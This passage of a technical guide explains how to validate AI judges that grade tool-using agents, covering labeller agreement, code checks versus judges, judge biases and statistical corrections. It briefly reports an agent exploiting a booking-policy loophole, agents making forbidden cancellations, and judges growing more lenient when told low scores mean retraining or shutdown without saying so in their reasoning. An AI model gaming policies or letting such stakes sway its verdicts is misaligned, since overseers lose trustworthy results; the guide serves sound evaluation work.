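| Only labeller B passes | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.375 | 0.60 |

In the first set, each labeller passes 80 trials and fails 20. By chance, they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. In the second set, each labeller passes half the trials, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Agents that usually succeed produce data like the first set, so 80% agreement may be less impressive than it sounds.

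Numerical scores have the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that human raters and the AI judge differed by an average of 0.42 points on a five-point scale, and calls this strikingly low. But three of the models it tested had average scores between 3.73 and 3.88. If most individual scores were also close to 4, a judge that gave everything a 4 might have matched the human raters almost as well.

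Low agreement between labellers limits how much their labels can show about a judge. If labeller A's verdicts in the first set are treated as the standard and labeller B is scored as though B were the judge, B passes 70 of the 80 cases that A passed, a sensitivity of 0.875, but fails only 10 of the 20 that A failed, a specificity of 0.5. A judge that appears to miss half the failures may therefore be doing as well as a second person would.

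Even a perfect judge would score badly against noisy labels. For example, if a labeller mislabels 10% of 80 good trials and 10% of 20 bad ones, they fail 26 trials, of which 18 are bad and 8 are good. A perfect judge fails only 18 of those 26, so its measured specificity is 18/26, or about 0.69. Mistakes that the labellers and the judge share raise its score instead. If a courteous ending misleads both, they will agree on trials they both got wrong.

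Agreement between labellers can be low when they judge agents. Im's labellers reached a kappa of only 0.306 on policy compliance. The labellers' written reasons help to find the cause. If they read a rule differently, the rubric needs work, and if one of them overlooked a tool call, the labelling needs work. Sometimes neither labeller has made a mistake, because the trial supports both verdicts.

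### Trials with more than one reasonable verdict

A single rater may consider several ratings of the same trial correct, which *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls rating indeterminacy. The flight-booking loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found is a plausible example. A careful reader could pass the trial because the customer got a better result within the letter of the policy, or fail it because the agent defeated the policy's purpose. In ordinary disagreement, by contrast, two people may each be certain of opposite answers.

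Most labelling forms allow only one answer, which discards information that nobody can recover afterwards. Suppose 100 people must choose between pass and fail, and 60 choose pass. Perhaps 60 consider only a pass reasonable and 40 consider only a fail reasonable. Or perhaps 20 consider only a pass reasonable, while the other 80 would accept either and split evenly. The labels are the same in both cases, but a fail is acceptable to 40 people in the first and 80 in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the forced choices determine the underlying views only if the instructions cover every such case, for example by adding a "maybe" option for trials where both answers are reasonable.

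Making raters choose a single answer when several are reasonable can change which judge an evaluator picks. Guerdan and colleagues compared commercial models on 11 rating tasks, such as detecting toxic comments and factual errors. They ranked the judges by agreement with people's forced choices, and then by agreement with "response sets", in which a rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. On toxicity, the judge that ranked first of eight by response sets ranked seventh by forced choice. The final version of the paper, which covers nine models, reports that validating against forced choices selected judges up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

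These figures show what could happen more than what usually does. The researchers had people's forced choices but had to simulate their response sets. They varied the chance that someone who had chosen the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. When that chance was below about 20–30%, the best conventional measure, which compares the full spread of human answers with the judge's, did nearly as well as the new one.

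For agent trials, the easiest remedy is to give labellers a third option, "either verdict is defensible", and tell them to use it only when the policy supports both verdicts. A separate option for missing evidence keeps logging failures out of this category. If the form can't change, labellers can mark every reasonable verdict, either for all trials, which takes more effort, or for a small subset. In the simulations, collecting both single-verdict and all-reasonable-verdicts ratings for 100 items recovered most of the benefit. An adjudicator shouldn't force trials where either verdict is defensible into pass or fail. The evaluator can exclude them when calculating sensitivity and specificity, but should report how many were excluded, because removing hard cases makes the judge look better.

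### When a judge may replace a labeller

Since people disagree, a judge doesn't have to match every human label to be useful. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether the judge represents a group of labellers as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three labellers and, by the paper's estimate, 50 to 100 labelled items.

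With three labellers and 100 trials, the evaluator first sets labeller A aside and checks, for each trial, whether A or the judge agrees better with the other two. Suppose A does better on 15 trials, the judge does better on 10, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good as A on 85% of trials, 5 points below the 90% on which A is at least as good as the judge.

Because a judge is cheaper than a person, the test allows it to do somewhat worse than the labeller. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled labellers and 10 for crowdworkers. A t-test then checks whether the gap is reliably smaller than the allowance. In this example, the gap is reliably smaller than 20 points (t = −3.0) but not reliably smaller than 10 (t = −1.0). The evaluator repeats the test for B and C and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes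 if it succeeds against at least half of the labellers.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. In the dataset of skin lesion pictures, the models passed on colour but struggled with shape, which is another reason to test a judge separately on each quality. None of the datasets consisted of transcripts of agents using tools.

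The allowance can let a useless judge pass the test when failures are rare. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 trials, marking 90 as successes and 10 as failures, and the judge marks all 100 as successes. The judge ties with each expert on 90 trials and loses on 10. This 10-point gap is well within the allowance of 20 points (t = −3.3), so the judge passes the test even though it caught no failures. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified procedure for unbalanced labels, which evaluators of agents will often need.

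In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make the allowance depend on how much the people disagree. Their test repeatedly draws at least three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures agreement within the group before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. Where the experts are unanimous, the allowance is zero, so the judge that passes everything would fail. Different people can label different items, which helps when the transcripts are too long for one person to get through them all. Across 20 datasets, 18 judges passed in 35% of 201 combinations, or 47% when each judge used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where chance-corrected agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below that people share too little judgement for a model to reproduce.

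Both tests take the human labels as given. In the Calderon test, the ideal judge for pass-or-fail labels always matches the majority of labellers. If the labellers saw the judge's suggestions first, the majority will have moved towards the judge, and the judge may pass for that reason alone.

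## Choosing what the judge sees and testing its verdicts

If no judge has influenced the labels, an evaluator can run several graders on the same trials and see which mistakes each one makes. The evaluator has to choose whether software or a language model should grade each quality and, if a language model does, what evidence it should get: the transcript, the end state, the policy, the reference answer or other agents' work.

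### Code check or AI judge

Code works well for checking requirements that can be stated as facts about the environment, and a judge works well for those that depend on meaning. But a code check tests only what its designers wrote down, which may differ from what the customer asked for.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review the full records of 496 trials from four benchmarks of tool-using agents. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5%. The rate was 9.8% for the retail part of tau2-bench and 20% for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which are both graded mainly by code. It was 13.5% for MCP-Atlas and 30.5% for LiveMCPBench, which use AI judges. Both kinds of grader need checking, but these figures don't show which is better in general, because the benchmarks have different tasks.

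In one tau2-bench trial, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what their other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. The trial still failed because the grading code searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another trial, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred them to a human without processing either return. This trial passed because the expected end state was an unchanged database. Comparing end states can't distinguish a correct refusal from a failure to do anything.

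AI judges can add to the variation in an agent's scores. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times, and its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. By default, the benchmark's software has a language model write new success criteria for each task on every run and a judge apply them. The agent also behaved differently from run to run, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the spread came from the grading. Repeatedly grading one stored set of trials would have isolated the variation due to grading.

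On web tasks, such as finding a listing for a phone and posting an offer, code checks tend to fail successful trials, while AI judges tend to pass failed ones. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues had experts label 1,302 trials from five benchmarks of such tasks. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes given by the benchmarks' own code checks, but those checks passed only 55.9% of the trials the experts considered successful. The most precise of the 12 judges, a version of GPT-4o, passed 83.1% of the successful trials, but only 69.8% of the trials it passed were successful.

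That last figure is the judge's precision, which depends on how often the agents succeed. If a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 and half of all trials are successful, 80% of its passes are correct. If only a tenth are successful, the same judge's precision drops to 31%. Lù and colleagues focus on precision because developers often train agents on the trials that a judge passed, and every false pass puts a failure into the training data. An evaluator measuring an agent's success rate also has to worry about the successes that a code check misses.

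One way to combine the two is to let code decide everything it can. In Tool-Veritas, a benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues propose, code first checks whether the agent made the required changes to the environment. A judge then grades only the qualities that code can't check, and it can't overturn a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts. In the other 19, the benchmark failed an agent that the experts judged successful. Two of the paper's four authors work for the company CoreThink AI, and the team tested its own design on its own tasks, so the result needs independent confirmation. The design also depends on correct checks, because if a check required "1628", the judge couldn't pass the agent that answered $708.

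### Four evaluators on the same trials

The study that supplied the airline cancellation shows how much a verdict can depend on the evidence behind it. Im used 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from tau2-bench. Two agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted each task three times under each of four safeguard settings, which makes 2,160 trials. Four automated evaluators scored all of them:

- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the required actions with the reference answer.
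- An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the customer's scenario and the transcript.
- A second version of this judge also read the policy.
- A one-bit check compared two facts: whether the task called for a database write, and whether a write occurred. It passed the trial if the two matched.

When the judge evaluated a trial twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of trials, barely more than the 53.4% it would have reached by passing every trial. It passed about 96% of all trials, including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed.

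The benchmark can also be wrong, so Im compared all four evaluators with blind human labels on 120 trials, weighted to represent the full set. The table shows the results for judging whether the agent handled the task correctly.

| Evaluator | Agrees with humans | False passes | False fails | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
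| AI judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| AI judge with policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| One-bit check | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The false passes and false fails are shares of all trials. The paper describes its false-pass figure as a share of the trials that humans failed, but the numbers add up to 100% only if it is a share of all trials. By the weighted estimate, humans would fail about 43% of trials, so a judge that wrongly passes 39.9% of all trials misses more than nine in ten failures. The last two columns follow from this calculation. The judge's verdicts contained very little information about whether the agent had succeeded. For comparison, a program that passed 96% of trials at random would have a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.04.

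Eleven of the labelled trials contained a forbidden write, like the airline cancellation, and both versions of the judge passed all 11. Because 57 of the 120 transcripts exceeded the judge's length limit for input, Im reran both versions on the complete transcripts. The judge without the policy then passed 10 of the 11, and the judge with the policy still passed all of them. For this model, at least, neither the missing policy nor the missing text explains the judge's failure to catch these writes.

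The one-bit check caught all 11 forbidden writes, but the definition guaranteed this. A trial counted as a forbidden write if the agent made a write that the task didn't call for and the humans considered the database decision wrong, and the check fails every trial with such a write. It failed only 6 of the 67 trials where the humans approved of the database decision. Of the 53 where they didn't, it caught 24, while the benchmark's scoring caught 40. Of the 29 it missed, 25 involved a write that the task did call for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

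The check takes little compute, but it uses part of the reference answer, because someone has to decide in advance whether each task calls for a database write. Im suggests that companies could specify this for each type of request. That would work for booking lookups, which should never change the database, but not for cancellations, because the airline's policy allows some and forbids others. The company would have to turn the policy's conditions into code or have a person decide each case.

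### Stronger judges and the policy document

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, so I repeated the test on the 120 labelled trials with GPT-4.1 and with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model from the same developer. The judges read complete transcripts, with and without the policy. The last column covers the 55 trials the humans approved on all three qualities.

| Judge | Policy supplied | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct trials failed (of 55) |
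|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0 | 40 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than the smaller models. It agreed with the humans about task handling on 73.7% of trials, and its false passes and false fails were about equally common. With the policy, it caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 correct trials, and its agreement fell to 58%. The policy had almost no effect on the smaller models. One possible reason GPT-5.6 Sol became too strict is that the human labellers excused a misstep if the agent corrected it before the end of the conversation, while a judge given the policy may fail any departure from it. Im did not test this explanation.

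None of the six versions did significantly better than the one-bit check on task handling or database decisions, and all six did significantly worse than the benchmark's scoring. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol and the one-bit check are equally good. With 120 trials, the difference between them on task handling could plausibly be anything from 14 points in the check's favour to 8 points in the judge's. The figure for forbidden writes, 6 passes in 11 trials, is even less certain. If the trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 23% and 83%.

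On policy compliance, no evaluator did better than a rule that answers "compliant" every time. This rule would agree with the humans on 68.8% of trials, compared with 60–67% for the four main evaluators and 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy. This result is hard to interpret because agreement between the labellers was low, so some of the labels may be wrong.

The study has other limits. The two labellers were Im and a colleague at the same company. The agents were models from April 2025, and newer ones may break rules less often or in less obvious ways. All the judges came from one developer and used much the same prompt. The finding that probably applies best to other agents and judges is that a judge can be consistent, read the tool call that broke the rule, and still mark the trial as a pass.

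### More evidence and better evidence

A judge can also fail because the software that prepares its input removes a crucial fact. Besides the retail trial with the missing authentication, Im describes another in which the same checking model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because the conversation did not confirm that the order was still pending. The environment had returned the order's status, but it started at character 950 of a tool result that the software had cut off at character 800. In the retail tasks, 59% of tool results were longer than 800 characters. Before blaming a judge for a wrong verdict, an evaluator should read exactly the text that the judge received.

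Giving a judge more evidence doesn't reliably help. Lù and colleagues tested a GPT-4o mini judge with a screenshot of the final web page, a structured text description of it, both, or neither. The judge passed 73.9% of the successful trials with neither, 86.1% with the text description alone, and 81.7% with both. Its precision stayed between 61% and 65% throughout. It was almost useless at detecting unintended side effects. Whatever it saw, only about 7% of the trials it flagged had side effects according to the experts.

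An evaluator can give the judge tools to inspect the environment itself instead of preparing a fixed package of evidence. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges of this kind. According to its project page, it contains 155 tasks in search, data systems and graphical interfaces, with final states that the software can restore for each judge. In the airline example, such a judge could look up the reservation instead of relying on the agent's closing message. It would still need the policy to determine whether the cancellation was allowed. The evaluator would also have to log the judge's queries, because they become part of the evidence for its verdict.

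### When a reference answer helps the judge

Evidence is mixed on whether showing the judge the reference answer improves its verdicts. For *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), Verma, Saha and colleagues generated 3,808 business tasks, each with a correct sequence of tool calls. Each request came in easy, medium and hard versions, and the harder versions were more ambiguous. Five models planned the tool calls without carrying them out. Six judges then scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four qualities: the choice of tools, their parameters, the order of the calls and how much of the request they covered.

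The study compared judges' scores with those of a code check, which compared each plan with the reference sequence. A judge's match is 1 minus the gap between its score and the code's, averaged over qualities and plans. If the code gives 0.75 and the judge gives 1, the gap is 0.25 and the match is 0.75. These figures therefore show how closely judges reproduce the code check, not how often they are right.

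Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests without a reference answer, all six judges had a match of 77–82%, regardless of their size. They call this a ceiling that a more capable judge can't exceed. In their detailed results, the match depends more on the agent than on the judge. It was about 70% for plans by the weakest agent and about 84% for plans by Llama 3.3 70B, while the six judges differed by only a few points on any one agent.

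The prompt probably explains part of this pattern, because it made full marks the default when the judge had no reference. If a judge gives every plan a 1, its match equals the agent's average score, so weaker agents produce a lower match. Changing the default to 0.5 raised the match by 5.6 points for the weakest agent but by no more than 1 point for the three strongest. So for capable agents, the difficulty of the requests seems to matter more than the default.

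Reference answers improved the match for some judges, including QwQ-32B, but lowered it by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's loss came from the easier requests. On hard ones, the reference raised its average match from 79.7% to 80.8%. Verma and colleagues think these judges focused on the order of calls in the reference and penalized plans that would have worked equally well in a different order. That can't be the whole explanation, because the code check also penalizes plans that use a different order.

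A control experiment that replaced the reference with one from an unrelated task weakens the explanation further. On medium and hard requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the code check exactly as well with the wrong reference as with the right one. The presence of a reference seems to have changed its scoring more than the content did. QwQ-32B did about as well with a wrong reference as with none, so it may have detected that the reference was irrelevant. Evaluators can run the same control on any judge before trusting it with reference answers.

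A judge that follows a reference closely may also reproduce the code check's mistakes. One person scored 120 of the hard tasks and agreed with the code on 92.7% of scores, but on only 82.5% of parameter scores, where the code penalised harmless extras. QwQ-32B matched the code most closely when it had the reference, but ranked fourth when compared with the human's scores. People use judges mainly for their flexibility, which a reference answer can reduce. For tasks with several correct solutions, a list of required facts or conditions leaves the judge more flexibility than a single reference solution.

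Combining the judges didn't help either. On hard requests without a reference, all six together had a match of 79.5%, compared with 79.8% for the best judge alone. Averaging cancels errors only if the judges make different ones, and these judges tended to fail on the same plans. Letting QwQ-32B reason before it answered changed its match by at most 0.3 points. A detailed rubric raised the match by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and agent, but slightly lowered it on hard requests for a second pairing.

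### Work that has no checkable outcome

Some agents produce work, such as a research plan, that leaves no end state to inspect. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the labels in which they reported strong confidence.

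Experienced researchers would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so even the best model's result is only just distinguishable from guessing.

Selecting confident labels makes the human figure higher than it would be for ordinary proposals, but the models also benefited from these clear cases. Baig and colleagues measure agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which succeed. A low score therefore shows that a model can't stand in for these researchers, but it doesn't prove that the model's choices are worse. The practical result is the same for an evaluator, because human preferences are the only standard available without outcomes to check.

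### Context that should not affect the verdict

The policy and the end state are relevant to whether a trial succeeded, but the judge may also see information that is irrelevant. When several agents work together, for example, the transcript of one agent's work often includes the others' answers.

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated the effect of such answers on the agent from their effect on the judge. A model first answered, on its own, a question such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. It then read the views of six named people, who in some trials all wrongly said arthritis, and answered again. Judges rated this second answer twice on a five-point scale, once with the six views and once without. The answer was identical both times, so any systematic difference in the ratings had to come from the judge.

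Across six judges and four models, seeing the other answers changed the ratings. Compared with the blind ratings, the group's influence on the agent looked larger with some judges and smaller with others. Two evaluators could therefore test the same group of agents and reach different conclusions only because they chose different judges. The experiment used short answers to questions, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in long trials with tools.

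The safest approach is to hide other agents' opinions when the judge grades a final answer. The judge may still need the other agents' messages to assess whether an agent used the information it had. In that case, an evaluator can run the judge with and without those messages and report the two results separately.

The same experiment also shows that relevant context can help a judge. When Guerra and colleagues gave the judges answers known to be correct, the judges rated only 73.3% of them as 4 or 5. That share rose to 97.5% when the prompt included the benchmark's correct answer. A reference clearly helped here, unlike with tool-call plans, perhaps because a factual question has one right answer while a task may have several good solutions.

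Information about the consequences of its scores can also influence a judge. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models judge the same 1,520 stored responses, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful, under each of four system prompts. One prompt was neutral. The others added that the evaluated model would be retrained if it scored low, permanently shut down if it scored low, or deployed to millions of users if it scored high. This produced 18,240 judgements.

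The judges usually became more lenient. In the paper's headline result, the share of borderline harmful responses that a DeepSeek-R1 model flagged as unsafe fell by 9.8 points, from 33.1% to 23.3%, after a promise of deployment. On the same responses, the largest drop after a threat was 7.1 points, when low scores meant retraining. The average shift on the two safety benchmarks was about 3 points. But on a third benchmark of general questions, all three judges became stricter about refusals after a threat.

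Some of the shift for DeepSeek-R1 may be ordinary variation, since the researchers ran it with random sampling and had it judge each response only once per prompt. The other two judges ran without this randomness and also became more lenient on average. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so a judge's explanation may not reveal that the consequences affected its verdict.

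A judge doesn't need to know what its scores are for, so evaluators can leave this out of the prompt. The transcript may still reveal it, for instance if the agent's instructions mention that the agent will be replaced if it fails the test. To check whether such a sentence affects the verdicts, an evaluator can have the judge score the same stored trials with and without it. This requires no human labels, but the evaluator should also run the unchanged prompt twice to see how many verdicts change anyway.

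### Testing the judge on damaged transcripts

An evaluator can add test cases to the labelled sample with little effort by taking a trial that people have confirmed as correct and damaging its transcript in a known way. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine kinds of damage for agents, including a wrong argument in a tool call, a missing step, an altered tool result and a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The judge sees the original and the damaged version and should prefer the original. The paper reports results only for ordinary text, so we don't know how well current judges do on the agent version.

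For the airline, the evaluator could take a trial in which the agent correctly refused to cancel, insert a successful call to the cancellation tool, and change the agent's last messages to politely confirm the cancellation. If the messages weren't changed, the judge could fail the trial just because the log contradicts the conversation. If the judge passes both the original and the edited version, it isn't distinguishing a forbidden cancellation from a correct refusal. The evaluator can run this test without labelling any new trials.

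Some kinds of damage don't turn a success into a failure. An agent that skips an unnecessary lookup may still have done the job, so a person should confirm the expected verdict for each kind of change. Artificial errors also tend to be easier to spot than real ones, so a judge that misses them isn't ready for use, and one that catches them all still has to be tested on real trials with human labels.

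## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

An evaluator can estimate a judge's error rates from human labels, then use simple algebra to correct the judge's scores on unlabelled trials. But the correction adds uncertainty, and with a weak judge the evaluator may do better to use the labels alone. The corrected score estimates the pass rate that the human labellers would have given, so the correction can't remove their mistakes.

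### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

Let θ (theta) be the true pass rate, meaning the share of trials that humans would pass. Let q1 be the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge passes a share q1 of the good trials and wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the bad ones, so its raw pass rate p is

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

The judge from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If an agent succeeds half the time, this judge gives it a pass rate of p = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, which overstates the true rate of 0.50.

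The same judge would understate a better agent's pass rate. Lee and colleagues show that its false passes and false fails cancel out when the true pass rate, θ, is 0.75. The raw score is too high below that rate and too low above it. An agent with a true pass rate of 20% scores 42%, and one with a true pass rate of 90% scores 84%, so the raw scores understate the difference between them.

Solving the equation for θ gives the corrected estimate:

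θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The Rogan-Gladen estimate corrects a judge's pass rate using the judge's error rates, which can be measured against human labels. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a judge passes 90% of the trials that really succeeded, fails 70% of those that really failed, and passes 60% of trials overall, the estimate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, which is the true success rate.

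The formula can also give impossible estimates. This judge should pass about 30% of trials even if all of them are bad. If it passes only 25%, the estimate is −0.08. An estimate slightly below 0 or above 1 may be due to chance, but one far outside that range suggests that the judge's error rates on these trials differ from those in the calibration set.

Lee and colleagues extend the method to judges that give grades. The evaluator then has to measure how often the judge gives each grade to papers of each true grade, which for six grades means 36 rates. In their simulation of 1,000 papers, the judge avoided extreme grades. It gave "weak accept" to 312 papers when the true number was 250, and the correction brought this down to 265. It gave "strong accept" to 43 papers when the true number was 50, but the correction raised this to 57, which was just as far off. With so many rates to estimate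 from 200 calibration items, the correction can add about as much error as it removes.

### Youden's J

The bottom line of the Rogan-Gladen formula is a standard measure of a test's quality called Youden's J:

J = q1 + q0 − 1

J equals the judge's pass rate on good trials minus its pass rate on bad ones. In the example, that is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the quality of the work has a J of 0, whether it passes everything, nothing or a random half. A negative J means the judge passes bad trials more often than good ones.

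The raw pass rate can be rewritten as p = (1 − q0) + J·θ. When J is 0.6, a true improvement of 10 points raises the raw score by only 6. Dividing by J restores the lost 4 points but also magnifies every error in p. If chance moves the raw pass rate by 1 point, the corrected estimate moves by 1.7 points when J is 0.6, by 10 points when J is 0.1, and by 50 points when J is 0.02. When J is 0, the judge passes good and bad work at the same rate, so the raw pass rate doesn't depend on the true one and the formula divides by zero.

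### The margin of error

Three quantities in the formula come from samples: the raw pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. If n is the number of judged trials, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of calibration trials that humans passed and failed, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

Suppose the judge has scored 1,000 trials and passed 60% of them, and the calibration set contains 100 trials that humans passed and 100 that they failed. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225, which sum to 0.00099. Dividing by J², or 0.36, gives 0.00275. The square root is 0.052, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.10, so the true pass rate is probably between 40% and 60%.

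An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 60% ± 3%, which looks much more precise but excludes the true value of 50%. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with this judge at each of 21 true pass rates. The ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained the true pass rate, except near a few rates where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected interval, slightly adjusted, contained it about 95% of the time.

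Even judging an unlimited number of trials would shrink the interval only from ±0.10 to ±0.09, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. More than half comes from the specificity estimate alone.

Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set and then choosing how many human-passed and human-failed trials to collect. In this example their rule gives 93 and 107, which is nearly an even split. The rule is also hard to follow, because nobody knows which kind a trial is until it has been labelled. Using the judge's verdicts to choose trials distorts the estimated error rates. If an evaluator labels 80 trials that this judge passed and 80 that it failed, humans would on average pass 60 of the first group and 10 of the second. The sensitivity then appears to be 60/70, or 0.86, and the specificity 70/90, or 0.78, instead of 0.9 and 0.7. Weighting each labelled trial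 by the number of trials it represents removes the distortion.

A much simpler method is to have humans label 200 random trials, ignore the judge and report the share that passed. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the interval is ±1.96 × √(0.25/200), or about ±0.07. This is narrower than the ±0.10 from the same number of labels plus 1,000 judge verdicts. The Rogan-Gladen method does worse because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the agent's success rate directly.

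A sufficiently good judge reverses this result. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where the true pass rate is 50% and the number of judged trials is unlimited. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None was good enough to beat human labels alone, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers, even GPT-4.1 mini was good enough to beat them.

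### Combining labels and verdicts with PPI++

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels both to measure the agent and to check the judge. It requires human labels for a random sample of the trials that the evaluator wants to measure. In its refined form, which *PPI++* (2023) introduced, the estimate is

human pass rate on labelled trials + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled trials − judge's pass rate on labelled trials)

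Suppose humans pass 47% of 200 labelled trials. The judge passes 57% of those trials and 60% of 1,000 unlabelled ones. The labelled trials seem to have been slightly worse than average, so the human figure is probably a little too low. With λ at 0.52, the estimate rises to 0.47 + 0.52 × (0.60 − 0.57), or about 0.49. Any leniency in the judge raises both of its pass rates, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

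The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. At 0 the method ignores the judge, and at 1 it becomes plain PPI, which takes every difference between the judge's two pass rates at face value. For m labelled and n unlabelled trials, the best value is

λ = θ(1 − θ)·J / [p(1 − p)(1 + m/n)]

In the example this is 0.15 / 0.288, or 0.52. As J approaches 0, λ does too, and the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen estimate divides by an ever smaller number. With λ at its best value, PPI++ is never less precise than the human labels alone. But the evaluator has to estimate λ from the data, so this guarantee holds only approximately in small samples.

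With the human labels alone, the estimate has a variance of 0.25/200, or 0.00125. PPI++ lowers it by [θ(1 − θ)·J]² / [p(1 − p)·m(1 + m/n)], which is 0.0225 / (0.24 × 240), or 0.00039. This leaves a variance of 0.00086, which gives an interval of about ±0.06. The table compares the methods for this judge and agent. The last column assumes the evaluator can run the judge on as many trials as needed.

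| Method | Interval with 200 labels and 1,000 judged trials | Labels needed for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.103 | about 640 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.069 | about 385 |
| Plain PPI | ±0.068 | about 290 |
| PPI++ | ±0.057 | about 240 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples when the labelled trials are a random part of the same data. They also derive the most precise estimate possible in this setting. For pass-or-fail verdicts it matches PPI++ with the best λ, so no other formula applied to the same verdicts would bring the number of labels needed much below 240.

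### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

The judge in the example reduces the labels needed from 385 to 240, a factor of 1.6. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this factor is at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. For pass-or-fail verdicts, ρ² = J²·θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]. Here ρ² is 0.375, so the limit is 1 / 0.625 = 1.6.

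The main theorem of the paper subtitled "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data" states that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's rate of agreement with humans is at least 50% but no higher than the agent's pass rate. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many trials it scores. The theorem applies to pass-or-fail scores, random samples and methods that give the right answer on average.

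The condition on agreement means the judge's mistakes are at least as common as the agent's failures. If an agent passes 90% of its trials, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 agrees with humans on 88% of them, so it makes 12 mistakes for every 10 failures. Its verdicts are of little use for locating the failures, and the factor falls to 1.3. At a true pass rate of 50%, the judge agrees with humans on 80% of trials and the theorem doesn't apply, although the factor is still below 2.

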